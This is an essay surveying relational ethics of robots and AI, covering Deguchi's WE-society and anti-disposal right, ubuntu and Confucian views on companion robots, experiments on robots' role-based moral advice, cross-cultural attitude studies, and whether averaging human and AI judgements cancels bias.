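According to the Montreal AI Ethics Institute's summary, Cindy Friedman uses ubuntu to argue that humanoid robots should not replace human company, whatever their benefits, because people become "more human" through interdependent relationships. A robot can answer kindly but doesn't need its owner, so someone who relies on it may lose the kind of relationship in which people become persons. This argument is strongest when the person could otherwise have had human company. A widower who would otherwise speak to no one may lose little by talking to a robot, although his family may then visit him less.

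Friedman and Jecker's group hold partly compatible views, since a robot like Klara might deserve good treatment and still be a bad substitute for a friend. They disagree about whether a robot can help somebody become a person, which depends on whether robots can ever return what people give them.

In the more recent *Research on the moral status of social robots based on relational continuity*, Liu and Wang (2026) find shortcomings both in theories that base moral status on inner properties and in theories that base it on relationships. They turn to the continuity of a relationship instead. One might want this change because, if being loved gave a robot moral status, a loved robot could have it while an identical but neglected robot had none.

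Some AI researchers now treat personhood as a status that a community confers, rather than looking for properties that would make an AI a person. On this view, calling an AI a person is a political claim about which obligations should take priority. This describes fairly well how people grant the status, but Mhlambi's history shows the danger, because colonial societies also conferred personhood on some people and withheld it from others. His criticism makes sense only if those societies were wrong about who deserved it.

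### Deguchi's rings of rights

Deguchi reaches rights for robots by a longer route. He calls members with moral awareness and will "active" agents, in contrast to passive ones such as current AI. A passive agent depends on others completely to fulfil its duty of being put to good use, but active agents also depend on others partly when they act morally. Deguchi concludes that the difference is one of degree and that every member is a moral agent. He then adds two further steps:

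- Every moral agent deserves some moral consideration.
- The most basic consideration should take the form of a right.

The claim about degree is the weakest part. A hammer's duty to be used well is surely just the carpenter's duty to use it well, because only the carpenter can fail to fulfil it. Deguchi could drop this claim and base the right on the action's need for the hammer, but he would then have to explain why being needed entitles a thing to consideration.

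Deguchi compares the ranking of members to the rings of a tree, with more substantial rights nearer the middle. At present only humans are in the innermost ring, while AI is in the outermost with other artefacts and stones. If the rights of two members conflict, the one closer to the middle usually has priority. If both are in the same ring, the other members should look for an interest that the two share.

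AI could move inwards. Deguchi (2024), in *人〈わたし〉と人格をもったAI〈e-ひと〉が共生する〈WE社会〉へ* ("Towards a WE Society Where People Live with AI That Has Personhood"), describes stages of AI development, including AI that can change its own ultimate goals, AI that is a moral agent and AI that fears its own death. He would give person-like AI the same rights as people, including the rights to own property and vote. He distinguishes a moral agent from a "moral vending machine" that can only do good and so deserves no praise for it. So engineers could get an AI into the innermost ring only by making it able to do wrong.

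Deguchi sees the risk and says people would owe such an AI the kind of upbringing they owe a child who will one day be stronger than they are. He thinks they should not make one until they can provide that upbringing. He also says people have no right to make artefacts they can't control. Taken literally, this clashes with his claim that nobody fully controls the others they depend on, so he presumably has a weaker kind of control in mind.

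For now, Deguchi gives things in the outermost ring one minimal right, the "anti-disposal right", which forbids anyone to dispose of an artefact or natural thing without a special reason. Such reasons include damage beyond repair and harm to society or the environment from continued use. He points out that people currently don't have to attach a note to their rubbish explaining why they are throwing it out. He would end that freedom and reduce owners to temporary "keepers", who must reuse or recycle what they no longer want.

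The right also lets Deguchi define punishment for something that feels no pain. If an AI treats people as slaves, or a user misuses it to support a dictatorship, it loses the right, and people may switch it off or scrap it. Engineers therefore don't need to make a machine capable of suffering just so that it can be punished. But a passive AI can't be deterred or feel guilty, so this punishment is closer to a product recall. It is also odd to punish a machine for a user's decision, although scrapping it may still be a sensible precaution.

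### Does a right shared with stones protect anything?

Moro worried that views like this have no particular implications for AI, because they make everything a moral patient, meaning something that people can wrong. Deguchi's rings partly answer this worry, since they let him treat a robot differently once it has moral awareness. They don't answer it for present-day robots, which are in the same ring as stones.

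*Law's Shifting Circles* (Leshem, 2026) describes how US lawmakers have for centuries protected objects such as flags, sacred sites and corpses because they saw them as extensions of God, country or man. These protections are effective, partly because they are selective. The law treats a flag differently from most cloth, and protecting it ultimately honours the country. Deguchi can't appeal to either reason, because he gives the right to everything and doesn't want it to depend on a higher being.

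Even the membership that the right depends on is unstable. Deguchi says that when a rider gets off the bicycle and starts work at an office, the bicycle leaves the rider's WE. People mostly throw away things they have stopped using, so the right might lapse just when it would protect the bicycle. He could reply that scrapping a bicycle is also an action that requires the bicycle, so the bicycle belongs to the WE that scraps it. He reasons this way about power, counting the people subject to it as members of the WE that exercises it. The reply works, but it makes a thing a member simply because somebody is destroying it.

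The right is also weaker than it sounds because Deguchi accepts recycling. A keeper could apparently have a working robot taken apart and its metal melted down, as long as somebody uses the material. The right therefore protects the metal much better than the robot, and it gives no separate protection to whatever distinguishes a companion robot from a stone, such as years of remembered conversations with a family.

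A critic argued in 2025 that the right could also imply too much. If cows, pigs and chickens had it, people could no longer eat them. Deguchi would have to either accept that conclusion, which is much more radical than anything he says about robots, or count a wish for meat as a special reason, which would make the exception very wide.

According to *Consider the Xenobot*, environmental ethicists almost all hold that artefacts have no interests and so no moral standing. The paper disputes this view. A xenobot is a tiny machine that biologists build from living frog cells, so it is hard to classify for anyone who draws a sharp line between living things and artefacts. Denying moral standing to a household robot is much easier to defend, because the robot is not alive and, as far as anyone can tell, cannot be better or worse off.

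Still, the anti-disposal right requires a person who wants to throw out a working machine to give a reason, and boredom doesn't count. A law requiring repair and reuse could have the same effect without mentioning rights. In practice, Deguchi's right works as a fairly good rule against waste.

### A working robot and a newer model

Suppose a household has had a companion robot for six years. It still works, but a newer model is out, and the parents want to scrap the old one. The daughter is fond of it, and her grandmother talks to it most afternoons.

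In his 2024 slides, **Deguchi** complains that society lets people discard their possessions merely because they are bored with them, and he denies that they have this right. It takes very little inference to apply his rule to replacing a robot with a newer model. The parents may not simply scrap the robot, but they may pass it on or recycle it. They could scrap it if running it did far more environmental damage than running the replacement. The inner-ring rule doesn't help the parents, because he denies that they have a right to dispose of things at will.

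**Confucian role ethics** has no established position on scrapping robots, so what follows is an inference. The parents may replace the robot, but they should part with it properly, since their daughter learns from how they treat a companion. In the *Book of Rites*, when Confucius's dog died, he had a pupil bury it and remarked that people keep worn-out curtains to bury their horses and worn-out carriage covers to bury their dogs. He was too poor to have a cover, so he gave the dog his mat. Throwing the robot in a skip would not meet that standard of care, even if the robot knows nothing about it.

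**Watsuji's** verdict is also an inference, and a less certain one. Masami Araki's *和辻哲郎「倫理学」の方法* ("The Method of Watsuji Tetsurō's *Ethics*", 2008) quotes him as wanting to escape the modern error of treating ethics as a matter of individual consciousness alone. He would therefore probably ask how the robot affects the relationships between family members. If the grandmother and the girl talk to each other through it, the parents should not remove it without involving them in the decision. If it keeps them apart, they may be better off without either model.

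**Hongladarom's** test is about suffering, though the verdict in this case is again an inference. He doesn't think present machines are conscious, so in his view the parents can't hurt the robot, but they can hurt the grandmother and add to the harm that electronic waste does to other people. A Buddhist would also be suspicious of wanting a new model just because it is new. But the daughter's attachment to the old robot may be a form of clinging too, so the best outcome may be to give it, with her agreement, to somebody it would help. Some Japanese owners held "funerals" for Sony's robot dog Aibo when nobody could repair it any longer. A ceremony like this could help the family let go without anyone having to believe the robot has died.

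**Ubuntu** thinkers would disagree about this case, though all of their verdicts here are inferences. Metz's theory gives a present-day robot no standing, so only the people count. Jecker and colleagues would object if the robot were like Klara, who sees a newer model arrive in the shop and ends the novel in a scrapyard, because the parents would be discarding a member of the community. Recycling the robot would be no better. Friedman would be more troubled by the grandmother's afternoons, because a newer model would not bring her human company.

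Under nearly all of these theories, the parents should slow down and consider the people around the robot, though the reasons differ. The verdicts differ more if the robot belongs to a man who lives alone, never liked it and can dump it without harming anyone. Those inferred from the other theories give him little reason to keep a present-day robot, apart from a Confucian concern for his character, but Deguchi still requires him to find it a new use. The right Deguchi proposes therefore matters most for a robot that nobody cares about, which is also the case where it is hardest to say whom the right protects.

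## What experiments and surveys show

No experiment can show whether the self is an "I" or a WE, because people would behave the same way under either description. But researchers can test some of the factual claims that relational thinkers make. Role ethicists expect people to respond when someone appeals to their roles. Writers who contrast an East Asian self with a Western one imply that people in the two regions want different things from AI. Deguchi claims that human thinking will remain indispensable no matter how intelligent AI becomes.

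### Robots that appeal to roles

The Colorado researchers who want to give robots Confucian roles have also tested how people react to such robots. In *Teacher, Teammate, Subordinate, Friend*, Wen, Han and Williams showed 120 people videos of a robot turning down an improper request. The robot simply refused, described the situation that made the request wrong, appealed to a role, or combined the last two. For example, when a student asked for an exam answer, the robot could say that the student was taking an exam, or that a good teacher doesn't give students the answers.

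People generally trusted the robot more, and felt they understood it better, when it gave any reason for refusing. Which reason worked better depended on the robot's role. Appealing to its role worked better when the robot was a subordinate refusing to give its supervisor a task, while describing the situation worked better when it was a teacher. The researchers suggest that if a robot refuses to give a student the answers only because it is the student's teacher, it implies that someone else could properly provide them. The two reasons worked equally well when the robot was a teammate and hardly mattered when it was a friend. Each role was tested with only one story, though, so the differences may come from the stories rather than the roles.

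In *Stealing Is Wrong... and Too Hard to Pull Off Successfully*, Hanson, Briggs and colleagues (2025) asked people how a robot should refuse an order that is both wrong and hard for it to carry out, such as throwing hot coffee at someone. They concluded that the robot should consistently give the moral reason, but they didn't compare roles with rules.

*Comparing Norm-Based and Role-Based Strategies*, by Wen, Kim and colleagues, reports a direct comparison from four online experiments with 316 Americans during the pandemic. Participants counted the words "a", "an" and "the" in two old texts. Between the texts, a robot in a video thanked them. It then told some that they were obliged to provide good data if they accepted payment, and others that a good paid participant helps researchers by providing good data.

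The rule never worked better than the role message, although the researchers had expected it to in such a short encounter. The role message worked better in only two of the sixteen tests across the four experiments. In one experiment, with 105 people, those who heard the role message counted more accurately afterwards than those who heard the rule or no reminder. In another, with 48 people, the role message improved people's attitude to working attentively. Neither message clearly changed how long people spent on the task, how strong they thought the norm was, or what they intended to do in future.

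The gain in accuracy appeared when people filled in a questionnaire about paid work between hearing the message and starting the second text. The researchers think the questionnaire made people reflect on their role, as Confucians recommend. This explanation is plausible, but they proposed it after seeing the results. In another of the experiments, people filled in the questionnaire at the same point but did not become more accurate, perhaps because they had already answered it once before they began. The researchers accept that some of their findings may be false positives.

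Kim, Wen and colleagues (2023), in *The impact of different ethical frameworks underlying a robot's advice*, then tested a robot in the same room as the participants. They gave 61 American students nine lottery tickets each, and the robot encouraged them to donate some to a charity for fellow students. It told half of them that helping people in need is morally right, and the other half that a responsible friend and member of the university would help. The median donation was four tickets among students who heard the moral rule and seven among those who heard the appeal to their role.

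This is the clearest success for role-based advice, but the result is fragile. The p-value was .048 on a one-sided test, which checks only for an advantage for the role, and a two-sided test would have missed the usual threshold of .05. Every group received advice, so the role may have raised donations or the rule may have lowered them. The role message also appealed to loyalty to one's own university, which might not lead people to help a stranger.

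Role-based advice from a robot did worse when the aim was to stop people cheating. Kim, Wen and colleagues (2021), in *Investigating Robot Moral Advice to Deter Cheating Behavior*, had people watch a video of a robot or a human before playing a dice game in which they could cheat. Some heard that cheating is wrong, some that it would make them cheaters, and some that a good member of their community of online workers wouldn't do it. The appeal to the role reduced cheating when a human made it, but none of the robot's advice had any effect.

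Kim, Wen and colleagues (2024), in *Can Robot Advisers Encourage Honesty?*, found the same in three further studies. None of the robot's advice deterred cheating, and people who credited the robot with more moral capacity were more likely to cheat. That is only a correlation, but the researchers suspect that people resent moral advice from a robot. People may feel that a robot shouldn't tell them how a good member of their community behaves. If so, role ethicists can't assume that advice that works between people will also work when it comes from a robot.

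These experiments mostly used American participants, so they don't show whether people who grew up with Confucian ideas would respond differently. Even if a message persuades people, that doesn't show that duties come from roles. Wen, Kim and colleagues warn that companies could use such robots to get people to overwork.

### What people in different countries want from AI

If Deguchi is reviving an East Asian idea of the self, his fellowship model might appeal more to people in East Asia. Ge and colleagues (2024) found some support for this in *How Culture Shapes What People Want From AI*. Chinese respondents cared less about controlling AI and more about connecting with it than European Americans did. African American respondents resembled both groups in some ways, so the difference doesn't simply follow national borders. Ge and colleagues called their findings preliminary, and what people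 say they want from an ideal AI doesn't show what would be good for them.

Newer work makes a simple contrast between East and West harder to defend. *Humanlike AI Design Increases Anthropomorphism but Yields Divergent Outcomes* (2025) describes an experiment in ten countries. People in Indonesia, Mexico, India, Nigeria, Egypt and Brazil saw the AI as more humanlike than people in Japan, South Korea, Germany and the United States did. When the researchers made the AI more humanlike, Japanese participants trusted it less and were less likely to see it as a friend or want to use it again.

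This result is evidence against the popular belief that Japanese people readily welcome humanlike machines. It is compatible with the fellowship model, because a fellow member of a WE need not resemble a human. But the experiment measured only immediate reactions to everyday conversations, and people may feel differently after months with the same AI.

In *CompanionSim* (2026), people in four countries gave AI very different initial ratings, but they didn't differ significantly in how they reacted when it behaved like a companion. Researchers who only compare average survey ratings could easily mistake differences in initial ratings for differences in reaction.

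*The GPT-4o Shock* (2025) examines online reactions after OpenAI replaced its GPT-4o model with GPT-5. Japanese-language users tended to describe losing a trusted partner, while English-language users more often protested or joked. The paper attributes this to a more interdependent sense of self in East Asia. But it notes that Japanese users are also more likely to tell personal stories online, which could produce the same pattern even if both groups were equally attached.

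Japan may not be a collectivist country today. *When AI Speaks, Whose Values Does It Express?* (2026) scores countries on individualism using the World Values Survey, a long-running international poll. Japan scores 4.07, above Germany at 3.38 and far above India at 2.08 and Nigeria at 1.94. Three leading AI models nevertheless gave advice that treated Japan as more collectivist than the survey responses indicate, perhaps because the models had learned old stereotypes from their training data.

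Japan's high score partly reflects acceptance of divorce and low religiosity. Someone can accept divorce, never visit a temple and still believe that nobody acts alone, so the score is weak evidence about how Japanese people understand the self. *What Do People Actually Want From AI?* (2026) notes that few studies have directly compared what people in different cultures want from AI. It also cites work in which gender, age and education were strongly associated with attitudes to AI, while national culture was secondary.

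### Measuring Self-as-We

Deguchi and researchers at the Japanese telecommunications company NTT have tried to measure his idea of the self. *「われわれとしての自己」を評価する* ("Assessing the Self as We"; Watanabe, Murata and colleagues, 2020) contains 22 statements for people to rate from "strongly agree" to "strongly disagree". Fourteen are about working in a team, such as feeling a team's failure as one's own. The other eight are more general, such as feeling some connection with people one has nothing to do with.

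The researchers analysed answers from 516 people in Japan. They checked that the statements belonged together using Cronbach's alpha, which is close to 1 when people who agree with one statement also tend to agree with the others. It was 0.84 and 0.70 for two groups of team statements and 0.83 for the general statements. In an early use of the scale, however, nearly half of the answers to the team statements were "neither agree nor disagree", which suggested that people found these statements hard to answer.

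Murata, Watanabe and colleagues, in *Measuring individual differences of Self-as-We*, therefore reworded the team statements and tried them on 1,082 Japanese adults. The share of neutral answers fell to 31 per cent. Alpha rose to 0.90 for the 13 team statements they kept, and was 0.87 for the general ones. People who worked in teams scored higher than those who didn't, and so did people who felt more united with their team.

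The scale is internally consistent, but it may mostly measure team spirit, since even a convinced individualist can be delighted when her team wins. Murata and colleagues dropped three statements about tolerating members who contribute little, have their own motives or pursue the goal in their own way, because these didn't fit with the rest. They thought such tolerance mattered more in large organisations than in small teams. But Deguchi insists that the WE never absorbs the "I", so the final scale leaves out part of what distinguishes his view from ordinary group loyalty. It also has no statements about AI or other machines.

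Researchers have mainly used the scale to study well-being and work. Murata, Watanabe and Deguchi (2020) used it during the pandemic to study whether people's view of their ties to others affects their mental health, regardless of how many ties they have. *働く場に対するSelf-as-We評価と従業員の属性の関係* ("Self-as-We Ratings of the Workplace and Employees' Characteristics"), by Tsuchiya, Akahori and colleagues, reports that people who scored higher on part of the scale were less prone to depression. In another study, high scorers viewed conversations more positively and trusted the people they talked to more. Neither result shows that thinking of oneself as part of a WE makes anyone happier, because people who are already happy may find it easier to feel connected.

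Toda, Yokoyama and colleagues (2023), in *共同行為の場を評価する Self-as-We尺度の開発* ("Developing a Self-as-We Scale for Places of Joint Action"), adapted the scale to rate workplaces rather than people. Tsuchiya and colleagues surveyed employees across the NTT group. The 2020 paper left comparisons between cultures for later research, so its results can't show that this sense of self is especially East Asian.

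### Do human and AI biases cancel out?

Deguchi's claim that human thinking will remain indispensable comes from physics. Since the mid-nineteenth century, physicists have measured quantities such as the speed of light by several methods, and the results have always differed. According to Deguchi, they adopted three principles in response:

1. Every method has a hidden bias that nobody can detect by using that method alone.
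2. The biases of many methods scatter evenly around the true value, like random errors.
3. Physicists should therefore use as many different methods as they can and average the results, so that the errors cancel.

Deguchi applies the same principles to all knowledge of the world. In his view, humans may be too attached to their own perspective, while current AI may reduce things too much to the average. Humans and AI should therefore work fairly independently, compare their conclusions and settle on something in between. If people left all inquiry to AI, nobody could detect its bias. He also rejects the idea, which he attributes to Alan Turing, that an AI is a computer people can't tell from a human, because such a computer would share human biases. He thinks humans will be indispensable for as long as they differ from AI, even if AI is far more intelligent.

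The argument depends on errors falling evenly on both sides of the right answer. Suppose the right answer is 100 and an AI says 102. If a human says 96, the average is 99, which is better than either. If the human says 106, the average is 104, and the AI would have done better alone. Averaging improves on the AI here only if the human's answer is between 94 and 102. One might hope for an even spread of errors with many unrelated methods, but there is little reason to expect it with only two, especially when AI has learned so much from human writing.

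Deguchi could give the better thinker more weight, but being different from an AI doesn't guarantee that a human has much to contribute. Suppose their errors are unrelated, and the human's are typically ten times as large as the AI's. The most accurate weighted average then gives the human's answer about 1 per cent of the weight. If the errors have a correlation of just 0.1, the best weight for the human's answer is zero.

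Physicists also abandon methods. In 1849 Hippolyte Fizeau measured the speed of light with a rotating toothed wheel and got a figure about 5 per cent too high. Physicists no longer average his figure with modern results. Different AI systems could check one another as different instruments do. Deguchi can reply that all AI systems may share a bias that only a human could notice. That is a good reason to keep people involved in inquiry, though such a bias may not exist.

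The best-known evidence on combining humans and AI comes from *When combinations of humans and AI are useful* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2024), which pooled 106 experiments published between 2020 and 2023. People working with AI usually did better than people alone, but on average they did somewhat worse than whichever of the two was better alone. Combining them helped when the humans were better than the AI and hurt when the AI was better. AI has improved enormously since then, so human involvement would probably now lower accuracy on many more tasks.

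In nearly all of those experiments, however, a person saw the AI's answer before making the decision, whereas Deguchi wants the two to reach their conclusions separately. Zöller, Berger and colleagues (2025) came closer to his proposal in *Human–AI collectives most accurately diagnose clinical vignettes*, combining separate diagnoses by physicians and language models for more than 2,000 written medical cases. The mixed groups were more accurate than physicians alone or models alone, because the two made different kinds of mistakes. This supports Deguchi's idea for models of that time, but a much more accurate model would leave physicians less to correct.

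The older experiments are also relevant to Deguchi's view that people should always have a final say in decisions that matter to them. A person who overrules a better-informed AI may make a less accurate decision. Deguchi can accept that loss of accuracy because he defends the final say as part of a person's autonomy, but then he can't also justify the final say by claiming that it cancels out errors.
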